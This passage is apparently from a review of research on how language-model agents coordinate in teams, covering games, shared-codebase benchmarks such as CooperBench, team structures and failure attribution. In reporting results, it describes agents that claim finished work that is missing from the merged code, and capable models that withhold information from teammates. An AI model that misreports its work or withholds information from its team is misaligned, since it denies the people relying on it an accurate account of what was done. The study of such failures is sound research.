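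Hayler and colleagues gave the models a short shared text telling them to avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one. The models then consistently gave up the 5 points. But the same text made them too cautious in games where players have to form a convention as they go.

Most of the models in that study were older, and those that wrote programs had to do it in one attempt. Newer models do far better when they can test and revise their work. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model two hours to write a program that plays the game. Its instructions were to make the program work with independently written partners, but it had no access to those partners while it worked. It could test the program with a copy of itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote stand-in partners to test against. In one of the new Overcooked kitchens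 that require a convention during play, the results were:

| Method | With its own partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play with added situations | 161 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 35 | 6 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. Similar training data may have helped, but memorised solutions probably don't explain the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens in the benchmark, and the programs also did well in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

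In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues tested agents with Dizdarević and colleagues' human-trained bots and with a bot that follows the H-Group's basic conventions:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human-trained bots | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
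| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the H-Group conventions in writing | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The written conventions helped a great deal with the bot that follows them, but not with the human-trained bots. In the last row, a neural network learned by self-play, but training also pushed it towards the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the conventions. This kept the high self-play score and gave the best results with both kinds of bot. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Hu and colleagues' test with people, because Chirra and colleagues count a game as zero if the team loses all its lives.

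### What a team's own score leaves untested

Testing a team only with itself doesn't show how its agents will perform with people or with other developers' agents. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, is a better test but still a limited one. The agents in the first row of the Hanabi table lost almost nothing in cross-play but scored only 4.41 with a partner that used human conventions.

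Agents from separate training runs can sometimes stand in for agents from separate developers. Wolski and colleagues trained agents with 11 variants of an Other-Play program for the card game Yokai. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one game and one research team, and it applies only to developers who agree to use the same method.

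More capable models don't automatically make better partners either. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise their own team's score, the more capable ones wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. When the models were told to work with strangers, the more capable ones did better at that. A developer that optimises only its own team's results may therefore make its agents less compatible with others as its models improve.

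The score can also hide how an agent behaves toward its partner. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T earned more points with people than the agents trained in varied kitchens did, but it collided with people more often, and they rated it lower as a partner. A team may still deliver plenty of soup if the person steps aside whenever the robot won't change its route. Tests of robots that work near people should count collisions and how often the person had to give way, separately from the score.

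Bots trained on human games are useful for finding such problems early, but they can't replace tests with people. Carroll and colleagues' imitation models, for instance, didn't adapt to their partners as the human players did. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

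## Coding agents that share a codebase

Two language-model agents that work on the same software can write to each other freely, unlike players of Hanabi and Overcooked, who can tell each other little or nothing in words. If both agents run on the same model, they probably have similar habits too. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such pairs work together and found that two agents that each add one feature to a program succeed much less often than a single agent that adds both.

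### One program, two features

CooperBench has 652 tasks, built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each must add a different feature. Each agent works in a separate workspace, sees only its own assignment and can take up to 100 actions. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. When both have finished, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all the tests.

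The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. For each group of features, the researchers also wrote a joint solution to confirm that the features can coexist. But in 77 per cent of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
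|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Khatua and colleagues report a 25 per cent success rate for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs, a little below the figures in their tables. Their abstract gives the average loss from working in pairs as 30 per cent, but this seems too low. Across all five models, single agents completed 1,039 tasks and pairs completed 558, a loss of 46 per cent. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on the hardest tasks because single agents usually fail those too.

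In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this drop is expected, because every feature has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, success would fall only to about 57 per cent with three agents and 47 per cent with four. The rest of the drop suggests that coordination gets harder as the team grows.

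### Ten messages and a wrong default

One of the failed tasks concerns Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. Its `groupby` filter puts items into groups, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The option had to be off by default to match Jinja's sort filter. Agent 2 had to add a `reverse` option, which lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the first few lines of the same function. If the agents edited those lines separately, Git, the version-control program that merges their work, would report a conflict.

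The agents realised this and exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about where to edit. Agent 1 announced that it would change lines 1161 to 1230 and told Agent 2 to put `reverse` immediately after `case_sensitive`. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 put both options into its own copy. In its status message, Agent 2 gave the default for `case_sensitive` as True, but Agent 1 had correctly written False. Neither agent noticed the difference, and the task failed. One sentence stating the exact default would have prevented this.

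Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents are good at *spatial* coordination (who edits which lines) but neglect *semantic* coordination (what the code should do). The agents' instructions may have contributed to this neglect. The researchers told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, name exact line numbers and divide files into non-overlapping sections, but did not tell them to agree on default values. They developed these instructions by adding a rule for each kind of failure they saw, as Tambe did with the early helicopter teams.

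### What the messages achieved

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts. When the researchers used only an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4 per cent of tasks with messages and 13.9 per cent without. But if an ordinary merge fails, CooperBench next tries keeping both agents' lines, then uses a small language model to resolve any remaining conflict. After these steps, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9 per cent of tasks whether or not they could send messages, so the messages had mostly prevented problems that these steps could fix anyway.

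The other four models didn't gain significantly from messages either, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on them. Depending on the model, up to 37 per cent of conversations contained needless repetition, and up to 21 per cent contained a question that the other agent ignored or answered vaguely.

Successful pairs sometimes communicated more precisely. In one run, an agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work, including who would add which import, so its partner only had to pick one. Khatua and colleagues found few such exchanges, mostly in successful runs, and the study doesn't show that they caused the success.

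### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs fail, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42 per cent).** One agent clearly says what it is doing, but the other acts as if this weren't happening. In one run, agent A said it would call a function that B was writing, and B said where it would insert the code. A then went ahead as if B's code would not exist, and the merge failed.
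- **Commitment (32 per cent).** An agent doesn't do what it promised, or the agents never make their promises specific enough to check. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had finished, but the merged program did not contain the check.
- **Communication (26 per cent).** The agents fail to exchange the information they need. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, and the partner never answered.

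These percentages correspond to 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the causes could easily have come out in a different order in another sample. The categories also overlap. The Jinja failure could count as a communication failure, because nobody asked about the default, or as an expectation failure, because Agent 2 wrote its own version of code that Agent 1 had already described.

The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the visible symptoms in all the failed runs, and its labels matched human ones in 48 of 50 cases. The most common symptoms were duplicated work (33 per cent) and incompatible designs (30 per cent). Git detects when two agents change the same lines, but it doesn't check whether the combined program makes sense. In one task, the agents agreed that the program would correct a photo's orientation before cropping it. Git merged their work without reporting any conflicts, but the code for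 correcting the orientation was missing from the result.

The agents work on separate copies, so neither can check the other's claims by looking at its code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that this is a particular problem for language models, because their training makes them wary of statements they can't verify. Such caution is sensible with an unknown user, but it may lead an agent to disregard true reports from its partner. The researchers did not test this explanation. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu adds that the agents' fluent language often hid failures instead of resolving them.

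### Differences between versions of the paper

The figures above come from the January 2026 version of *CooperBench*. An abstract for the ICLR conference lists 600 tasks. In the version for the COLM conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues merged expectation and commitment failures into one category and added another for trouble with version-control tools. The shares of 42, 32 and 26 per cent are based on the earlier classification.

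The October version also answers two objections. The best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could do its part alone, so the failures can't all be explained by agents being unable to write their own features. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents, so it is possible to divide such closely connected work successfully.

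### Results for later models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are models from 2025. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, report CooperBench results for two later ones, and also for Relic, their own system for coordinating agents:

| Model and tasks | One agent | Two equal agents | Leader and member | Two equal agents with Relic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all 652 tasks | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% | – |
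| GPT-5.5, 469 tasks without known flaws | 66.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55.3% | 27.7% | – | 59.6% |

A single GPT-5 agent had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than two equal agents working together. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 5 points, but the improvement may not come from the model alone, because the GPT-5.5 pairs also had Git. The CooperBench documentation describes this as an optional setting that lets agents fetch and merge each other's work before they finish. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate still fell by half when it worked as a pair.

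The second row shows results after Du and colleagues audited the benchmark and excluded 183 tasks. In some of these, the tests checked for details that weren't in the instructions. For example, a parameter was named `compress` in one feature's instructions but `compression` in its tests. Such flaws lower the scores of single agents as well as teams, and removing them didn't change the order of the three GPT-5.5 set-ups. The flaws make the human result surprising, because people can't guess unstated requirements either, but the human pairs may have worked on a sample with few flawed tasks.

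The exclusions also affect Relic's headline score. Relic scored 79.1 per cent on the 469 remaining tasks, compared with 74.4 per cent for the GPT-5.5 leader-and-member team. Before the exclusions, the two systems scored 63.0 and 63.5 per cent on the 616 tasks for which Relic had a result. The audit removed 147 of these tasks, of which Relic had passed 17 and the GPT-5.5 team 42. The audit took place while Relic was running, so the researchers may have found more flaws in the tasks that Relic failed. Relic also ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination. The 47-task comparison, in which all the agents used the same model, is better evidence that Relic helps pairs of agents.

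A newer benchmark shows that the problem has not gone away. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, consider agents that work for different developers and may not know about each other. It has two kinds of task:

- In *complementary* tasks, the agents' code has to fit together. One agent might write a function that returns a list while the other expects a dictionary. Their changes would merge cleanly, but the program wouldn't work.
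- In *contradictory* tasks, both agents have to change the same code. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another might want it in descending order. Both can have what they want, but only if someone writes a joint solution.

A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86 per cent of the complementary tasks and 62 per cent of the contradictory ones. Two agents unaware of each other solved 57 and 16 per cent respectively. The agents usually passed their own tests, so most could do their part of the work. Telling them that another agent existed didn't help significantly, and giving them a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents discussed the right subjects, but they sometimes read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

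The researchers had filtered out tasks that an ordinary merge of the reference solutions could solve, which partly explains the drop on contradictory tasks. Mediratta and colleagues argue that giving both requests to one agent instead becomes impractical when thousands of people send requests to the same codebase.

Chirra and colleagues found that newer coding agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners in card and cooking games. However, those agents could test their complete programs first, whereas an agent in the original CooperBench has to finish its part without running the combined code.

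### Two halves of a map

A coding task can fail for many reasons, so a simpler test helps isolate the effect of having a partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a six-by-six maze. Each agent saw a copy with about half the cells hidden, but the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could communicate in any format.

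The score measures how much of the way to the goal they covered:

score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *b* is the distance left when the agents' agreed route ends or becomes invalid. If the shortest path is eight steps and the agents stop two steps short of the goal, they score 0.75.

As a control, each model also solved the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse with the half-maps, so combining the information was hard for some. But nearly all the models did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the mazes alone, but pairs of o3 agents scored 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini only 0.39. Small models trained to imitate larger ones had some of the biggest drops.

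In one failure, two Grok 3 agents used clashing conventions for describing cells. One gave the row first, without saying so, and the other gave the column first. Their first messages didn't reveal the misunderstanding because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same under both conventions. The agents then confused one cell with another and rejected a move that was open. As in Hanabi, a symmetry in the task made two conventions equally good.

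The stronger o3 usually avoided this by first describing its coordinate system and the contents of every cell it could see, and asking about the cells it couldn't. When o3 was paired with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. When GPT-4.1 mini began with a vague suggestion to move right, o3 tended to copy that style and plan one move at a time.

This gave Davidson and colleagues the idea for a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening message and a weaker one takes over. A single message from o3 substantially raised the scores of pairs that otherwise consisted only of weak models. o3 could not have solved the maze for them, because it had seen only half of the map. Bringing o3 into a conversation that weak models had already started worked less well, and it helped less the longer they had talked.

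The models were mostly from 2025, and a maze is much simpler than a codebase. But the maze experiment shows that two copies of a capable model can fail even when neither has a difficult task of its own.

### When helping costs nothing

In the maze, agents usually seemed to try to help each other but misunderstood one another. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether agents help at all. In their turn-based game, agents lost nothing by sharing information, and every agent was told to maximise the group's revenue. The best strategy was obvious, and no agent could gain by withholding information. Yet OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Across the eight models tested, more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative.

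A low score could mean that agents don't know what to ask for, can't use what they receive or don't send what others need. Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication to separate inability from unwillingness. If a program sends all the necessary information and the team still does badly, the agents must have trouble using it. If a program makes all the requests and an agent still doesn't reply with the information, the problem is on the sending side.

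The researchers found that several capable models withheld information. "Unwillingness" here describes what the models did and doesn't establish a motive. A model might, for example, have treated the game as a contest because many games in its training data are contests. Whether an agent is withholding information still affects the choice of remedy. A clearer procedure may help an agent that doesn't know what to request, but one that withholds information may need different training, an incentive to share or a program that shares the information for it.

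o3 was among the best partners in the maze, but it left most of the group's revenue unearned in Yadav and colleagues' game. In the maze, neither agent could make progress without the other's agreement, which gave o3 an immediate reason to share its information. A single test of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different kind of team.

### What the theory of teamwork predicted

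The theories behind the helicopter teams predicted many of the communication failures. They hold that teammates have a duty to inform each other and need to fill the gaps in their shared method. The default value in the Jinja task was one such gap.

The theory of joint intentions also allowed for agents that declare commitments they don't hold, but offered no solution. A more ordinary version of this problem occurs when a coding agent reports work as finished but the work is missing from the merged program.

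Failures of expectation fit the theory least well. It assumes that an agent that receives and believes a message will plan accordingly. STEAM's designers could write rules to ensure this, but a language model can acknowledge a message and then act as if it had never arrived. The theory also didn't predict that agents would withhold information after being told to pursue the group's goal. It assumes that agents already share a goal, which an instruction in a prompt doesn't guarantee.

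The evidence on repairs favours procedures that make agents agree on a convention early or check the combined work. In the maze, a good opening message was often enough. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, agents that took turns editing one copy solved about half of each kind of task. This was much better than working in parallel on the contradictory tasks, but taking turns would be far too slow for a hundred agents.

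Relic goes further by turning agreements into rules that a program enforces. After repeated problems, agents can propose a rule, such as one requiring a second agent to review any change to a shared interface and run up-to-date tests. Once the team adopts the rule, the program can block changes that don't comply. In the CooperBench version, the two agents also had to review each other's work and submit the same combined code. Successes rose from 13 to 28 out of 47 tasks, but letting the agents see and test the combined code may have contributed as much as the rules did.

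In a separate experiment to isolate the effect of enforcement, Du and colleagues gave new teams no inherited rules, rules as text, or the same rules with a program to enforce them. The teams passed 25.4, 34.6 and 41.2 per cent of the tests respectively. Written rules helped, and enforcement probably helped further, although the confidence interval for the additional gain runs from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points. In the main experiment, adding the system for creating and enforcing rules raised average token use from 4.3 million to 7.3 million per run.

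Davidson and colleagues quote a 1996 warning from Grosz, who helped develop SharedPlans, that the abilities needed for collaboration "cannot be patched on". The successful repairs in these experiments are patches in this sense, since none of them retrained the models. They made teams more reliable, but they can enforce only what someone has specified. In the photo task, a test revealed that the orientation code was missing. Without that test, the merge would still have reported no conflicts, and both agents would have considered the work finished.

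## A controlled comparison of team structures

The coding experiments compared one agent with small teams, but covered only one kind of work and few team structures. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) varied both. It tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a team structure, and gave every structure the same prompts, tools and computing budget. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

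### One agent and four kinds of team

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent.** Three agents work without contact, and a program strings their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three agents and checks their results.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages.

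The models were from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
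| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On the financial tasks, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. On PlanCraft, independent teams lowered it from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

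The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The recipe takes one step to look up and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. A question about a company merger divides more naturally, because one agent can read the regulatory news while others go through the company's filings and assess the effect on its operations.

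Much of the gain on financial tasks didn't depend on coordination, since independent teams gained 57 per cent without exchanging a message. The scoring may have helped them, because Finance Agent grades answers against experts' lists of criteria, and three answers combined can satisfy more criteria than one.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measurements of coordination. Leaving out its smaller terms, adding agents changes the predicted success rate in proportion to

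0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero at *P* = 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45 per cent. Below that, extra agents tend to help. Above it, they have little left to add and the cost of coordinating them remains.

The paper reports that this threshold gave the right answer in 94 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, or 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The published success rates give the same figure if one compares each single agent with the best of its four teams. This comparison favours the teams, because each structure attempted only 20 tasks and the best of four scores probably includes some luck. For example, with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Terminal-Bench, the single agent solved three tasks and the four teams solved four, three,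 one and one, which counts as a case where teams helped.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The −0.236 term, which makes extra agents harmful at high success rates, is not significant after Kim and colleagues allow for having only six benchmarks (*p* = 0.105). The coefficient estimated at 0.040 could easily be zero or negative, so the position of the threshold is uncertain too. The finding that success rates are generally higher where the single agent does well remains significant (*p* = 0.004). So does a related term, which indicates that structures that let more errors spread do relatively worse when the single agent is already good (*p* = 0.030). The published abstract calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems fair.

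### Choosing a structure in advance

The full formula correctly predicted the best of the five structures for 87 per cent of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and a formula based only on the model's ability was right 54 per cent of the time. But the held-back configurations came from the same six benchmarks as those used to fit the formula. When the researchers tested three newer models on web research, the formula predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for each model, but a centralised or decentralised team did better in all three cases. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored 39 per cent and the single agent scored 45 per cent.

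The formula is worse at predicting the success rate itself. Its R² on held-back configurations is 0.373, so it accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates. A much simpler formula, using only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, has an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The formula can still rank structures well on a familiar benchmark, because ranking them doesn't require an accurate estimate of how hard the benchmark is.

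### What "error amplification" measures

The study gives single agents an error-amplification factor of 1, centralised teams 4.4 and independent teams 17.2. These factors are not ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks, centralised teams on 53.7 per cent and independent teams on 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate.

The factors of 4.4 and 17.2 come from an analysis of the tokens in execution traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Kim and colleagues define them as estimates of the extra work that results from coordination failures between agents. The figure for independent teams is hard to interpret under this definition, because they report no coordination failures in those teams, whose members never communicate. Each structure has just one factor for all models and benchmarks, and the factor alone did not significantly predict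 success (*p* = 0.658).

It is still plausible that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. Agents left out information they had already established at a rate of 8.3 per cent in centralised teams and 24.1 per cent in independent ones. But more elaborate structures introduced other mistakes, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, which occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid ones.

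### A small, fixed budget

Equal budgets keep a team from winning just because it does more work, but the budget was small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, so it had nearly 700 tokens per turn, while a hybrid team took 44 turns and had about 110. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning. This limit applies to a fixed budget, which an operator who can pay for more tokens could raise.

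The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Successes per 1,000 tokens fell from 67.7 for single agents to 13.6 for hybrid teams, although the two had nearly the same success rate. This implies that hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens, so the matched budget probably left out some of the tokens agents used to communicate.

### Does difficulty follow coupling?

Financial analysis and PlanCraft fit Brafman and Domshlak's finding that the difficulty of joint planning depends more on the coupling between agents than on their number. In PlanCraft, each move changes the inventory that the next move relies on, so an agent can do almost nothing privately. In financial analysis, the parts of a question hardly affect one another until someone combines them.

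The other benchmarks fit the coupling explanation less well. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score, based partly on how strictly its steps depend on earlier ones. WorkBench scored 0, the lowest possible, yet teams gained little there. Finance Agent and PlanCraft had nearly equal scores, 0.407 and 0.419, but opposite results. The score can't settle whether coupling explains teams' losses, because it is partly based on those losses. A fairer test would count the hand-overs each task requires before any team attempts the task.

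### Anthropic's research system

Companies that run agent teams for real work don't have to keep the budget equal. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the design of a research feature Anthropic introduced in 2025. A lead agent plans the research and typically starts three to five subagents at once, giving each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and clear boundaries. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to start more. Once it has enough information, another agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the sources.

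The detailed instructions were a response to early failures. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. But agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams about 15 times as many, so the team probably used nearly four times as many as the single agent. Anthropic says such teams succeed mainly because they use enough tokens. In its analysis of a web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

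Anthropic also considers teams a poor fit for work in which agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which agrees with the PlanCraft result. Its decision to put the stronger model in charge has less support. In Kim and colleagues' tests on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did slightly better than the reverse for all three companies' models. With Claude models, the weak orchestrator and strong subagents scored 42 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the reverse.

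To check quality during development, Anthropic had a language model grade reports for accuracy, completeness and choice of sources. The automated tests missed that early agents preferred websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers, but human testers noticed. Matching each claim to a source doesn't solve this problem if the source is poor. The design also limits supervision, because the lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish and can't redirect them while they work.

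### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's researchers divided the work at the top level. The official problem has four versions. Proving either of two would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving either of the other two would show that it can break down. The researchers gave different versions to different groups of agents, who could message others in their group. After nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers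 moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and added these to new prompts.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the agents divided the work, whether some directed others, or how they caught errors. It also doesn't compare the team with a smaller one at the same cost, so it is unclear whether the problem needed so many agents.

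The agents working on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the group of 10,000 produced nearly all of the tokens, each agent produced about 13 million, compared with 4,800 for a whole team in Kim and colleagues' study. The agents sent one message for every 48,000 tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams sent one for roughly every 450. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that OpenAI's agents did most of their work alone, as one would expect if the work was loosely coupled.

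The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted a method that he and Levent Alpöge had been using. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies this but acknowledges that the methods are similar. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had help choosing an approach, which is one of the hardest parts.

The Lean check lets people trust the result without trusting the agents. Lean would reject a proof containing an error, even one that had survived millions of messages, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the problem. A report on the semiconductor shortage has no equivalent check. Lean also doesn't check what the agents did while looking for the proof. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation for that, as in its other tests of advanced models, but it gives no details.

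### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

When a team produces a bad result, its developers have to work out what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of language-model teams into 14 modes:

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Violating the task's requirements; stepping outside the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
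| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

"Misalignment" here means that agents work at cross purposes, not that any of them has a harmful goal. Human annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then used a language model to apply the labels on a larger scale, and their dataset has 1,642 traces.

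Several of these modes also appeared in older systems. For instance, the helicopter company that carried on after running out of ammunition did not recognise when to stop.

Some failure modes seem to go with particular team structures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimate the probability of future events. In one case, the agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones made a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, so they illustrate the link between structure and failure but don't establish it.

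Incorrect checking is the mode most closely associated with failure in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the 14 modes to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Better checking would not necessarily have saved all the failed runs, because a run that ends with a wrong answer has usually passed some check by mistake, whatever caused the original error. With GPT-OSS-120B, incorrect checking also occurred in half of the successful runs.

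### Finding the agent responsible

Tomašev and colleagues' scheme for holding contractors liable requires finding out which agent caused a failure. The usual test of this is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error makes the team fail. Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act many times in one run.

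*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for a language model that screens the record directly. The model identified the right agent in 53.45 per cent of failures by hand-built teams and the right step in 18.97 per cent. For algorithm-designed teams, the figures were 42.06 and 29.35 per cent. The paper's own method, which models how errors spread from step to step, is better at finding the step, but it can miss the responsible agent when errors spread in ways it doesn't model.

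It is hard to tell why a team failed, partly because many failed runs end normally, without an error message. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models judged the same final answers and disagreed about why the teams had failed. Human labels also involve judgement, so a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, includes failures with a known cause. Its designers insert an error into a successful run and keep the new run only if it fails (*ReCast*, 2026). They have collected 12,326 such failures, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make by themselves.

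Some failures may have more than one cause. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that another dataset, Aegis-Bench, has 9,533 failed runs with 24,843 inserted errors, or about 2.6 per run. If one purchasing agent overspends because another reported its own spending incorrectly and a third didn't check, correcting only the earliest mistake leaves the other two in place. Attribution by direct screening is accurate enough to help a developer decide which part of a record to read first, but the developer should not penalise an agent on that basis alone.

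### How much damage one faulty member can do

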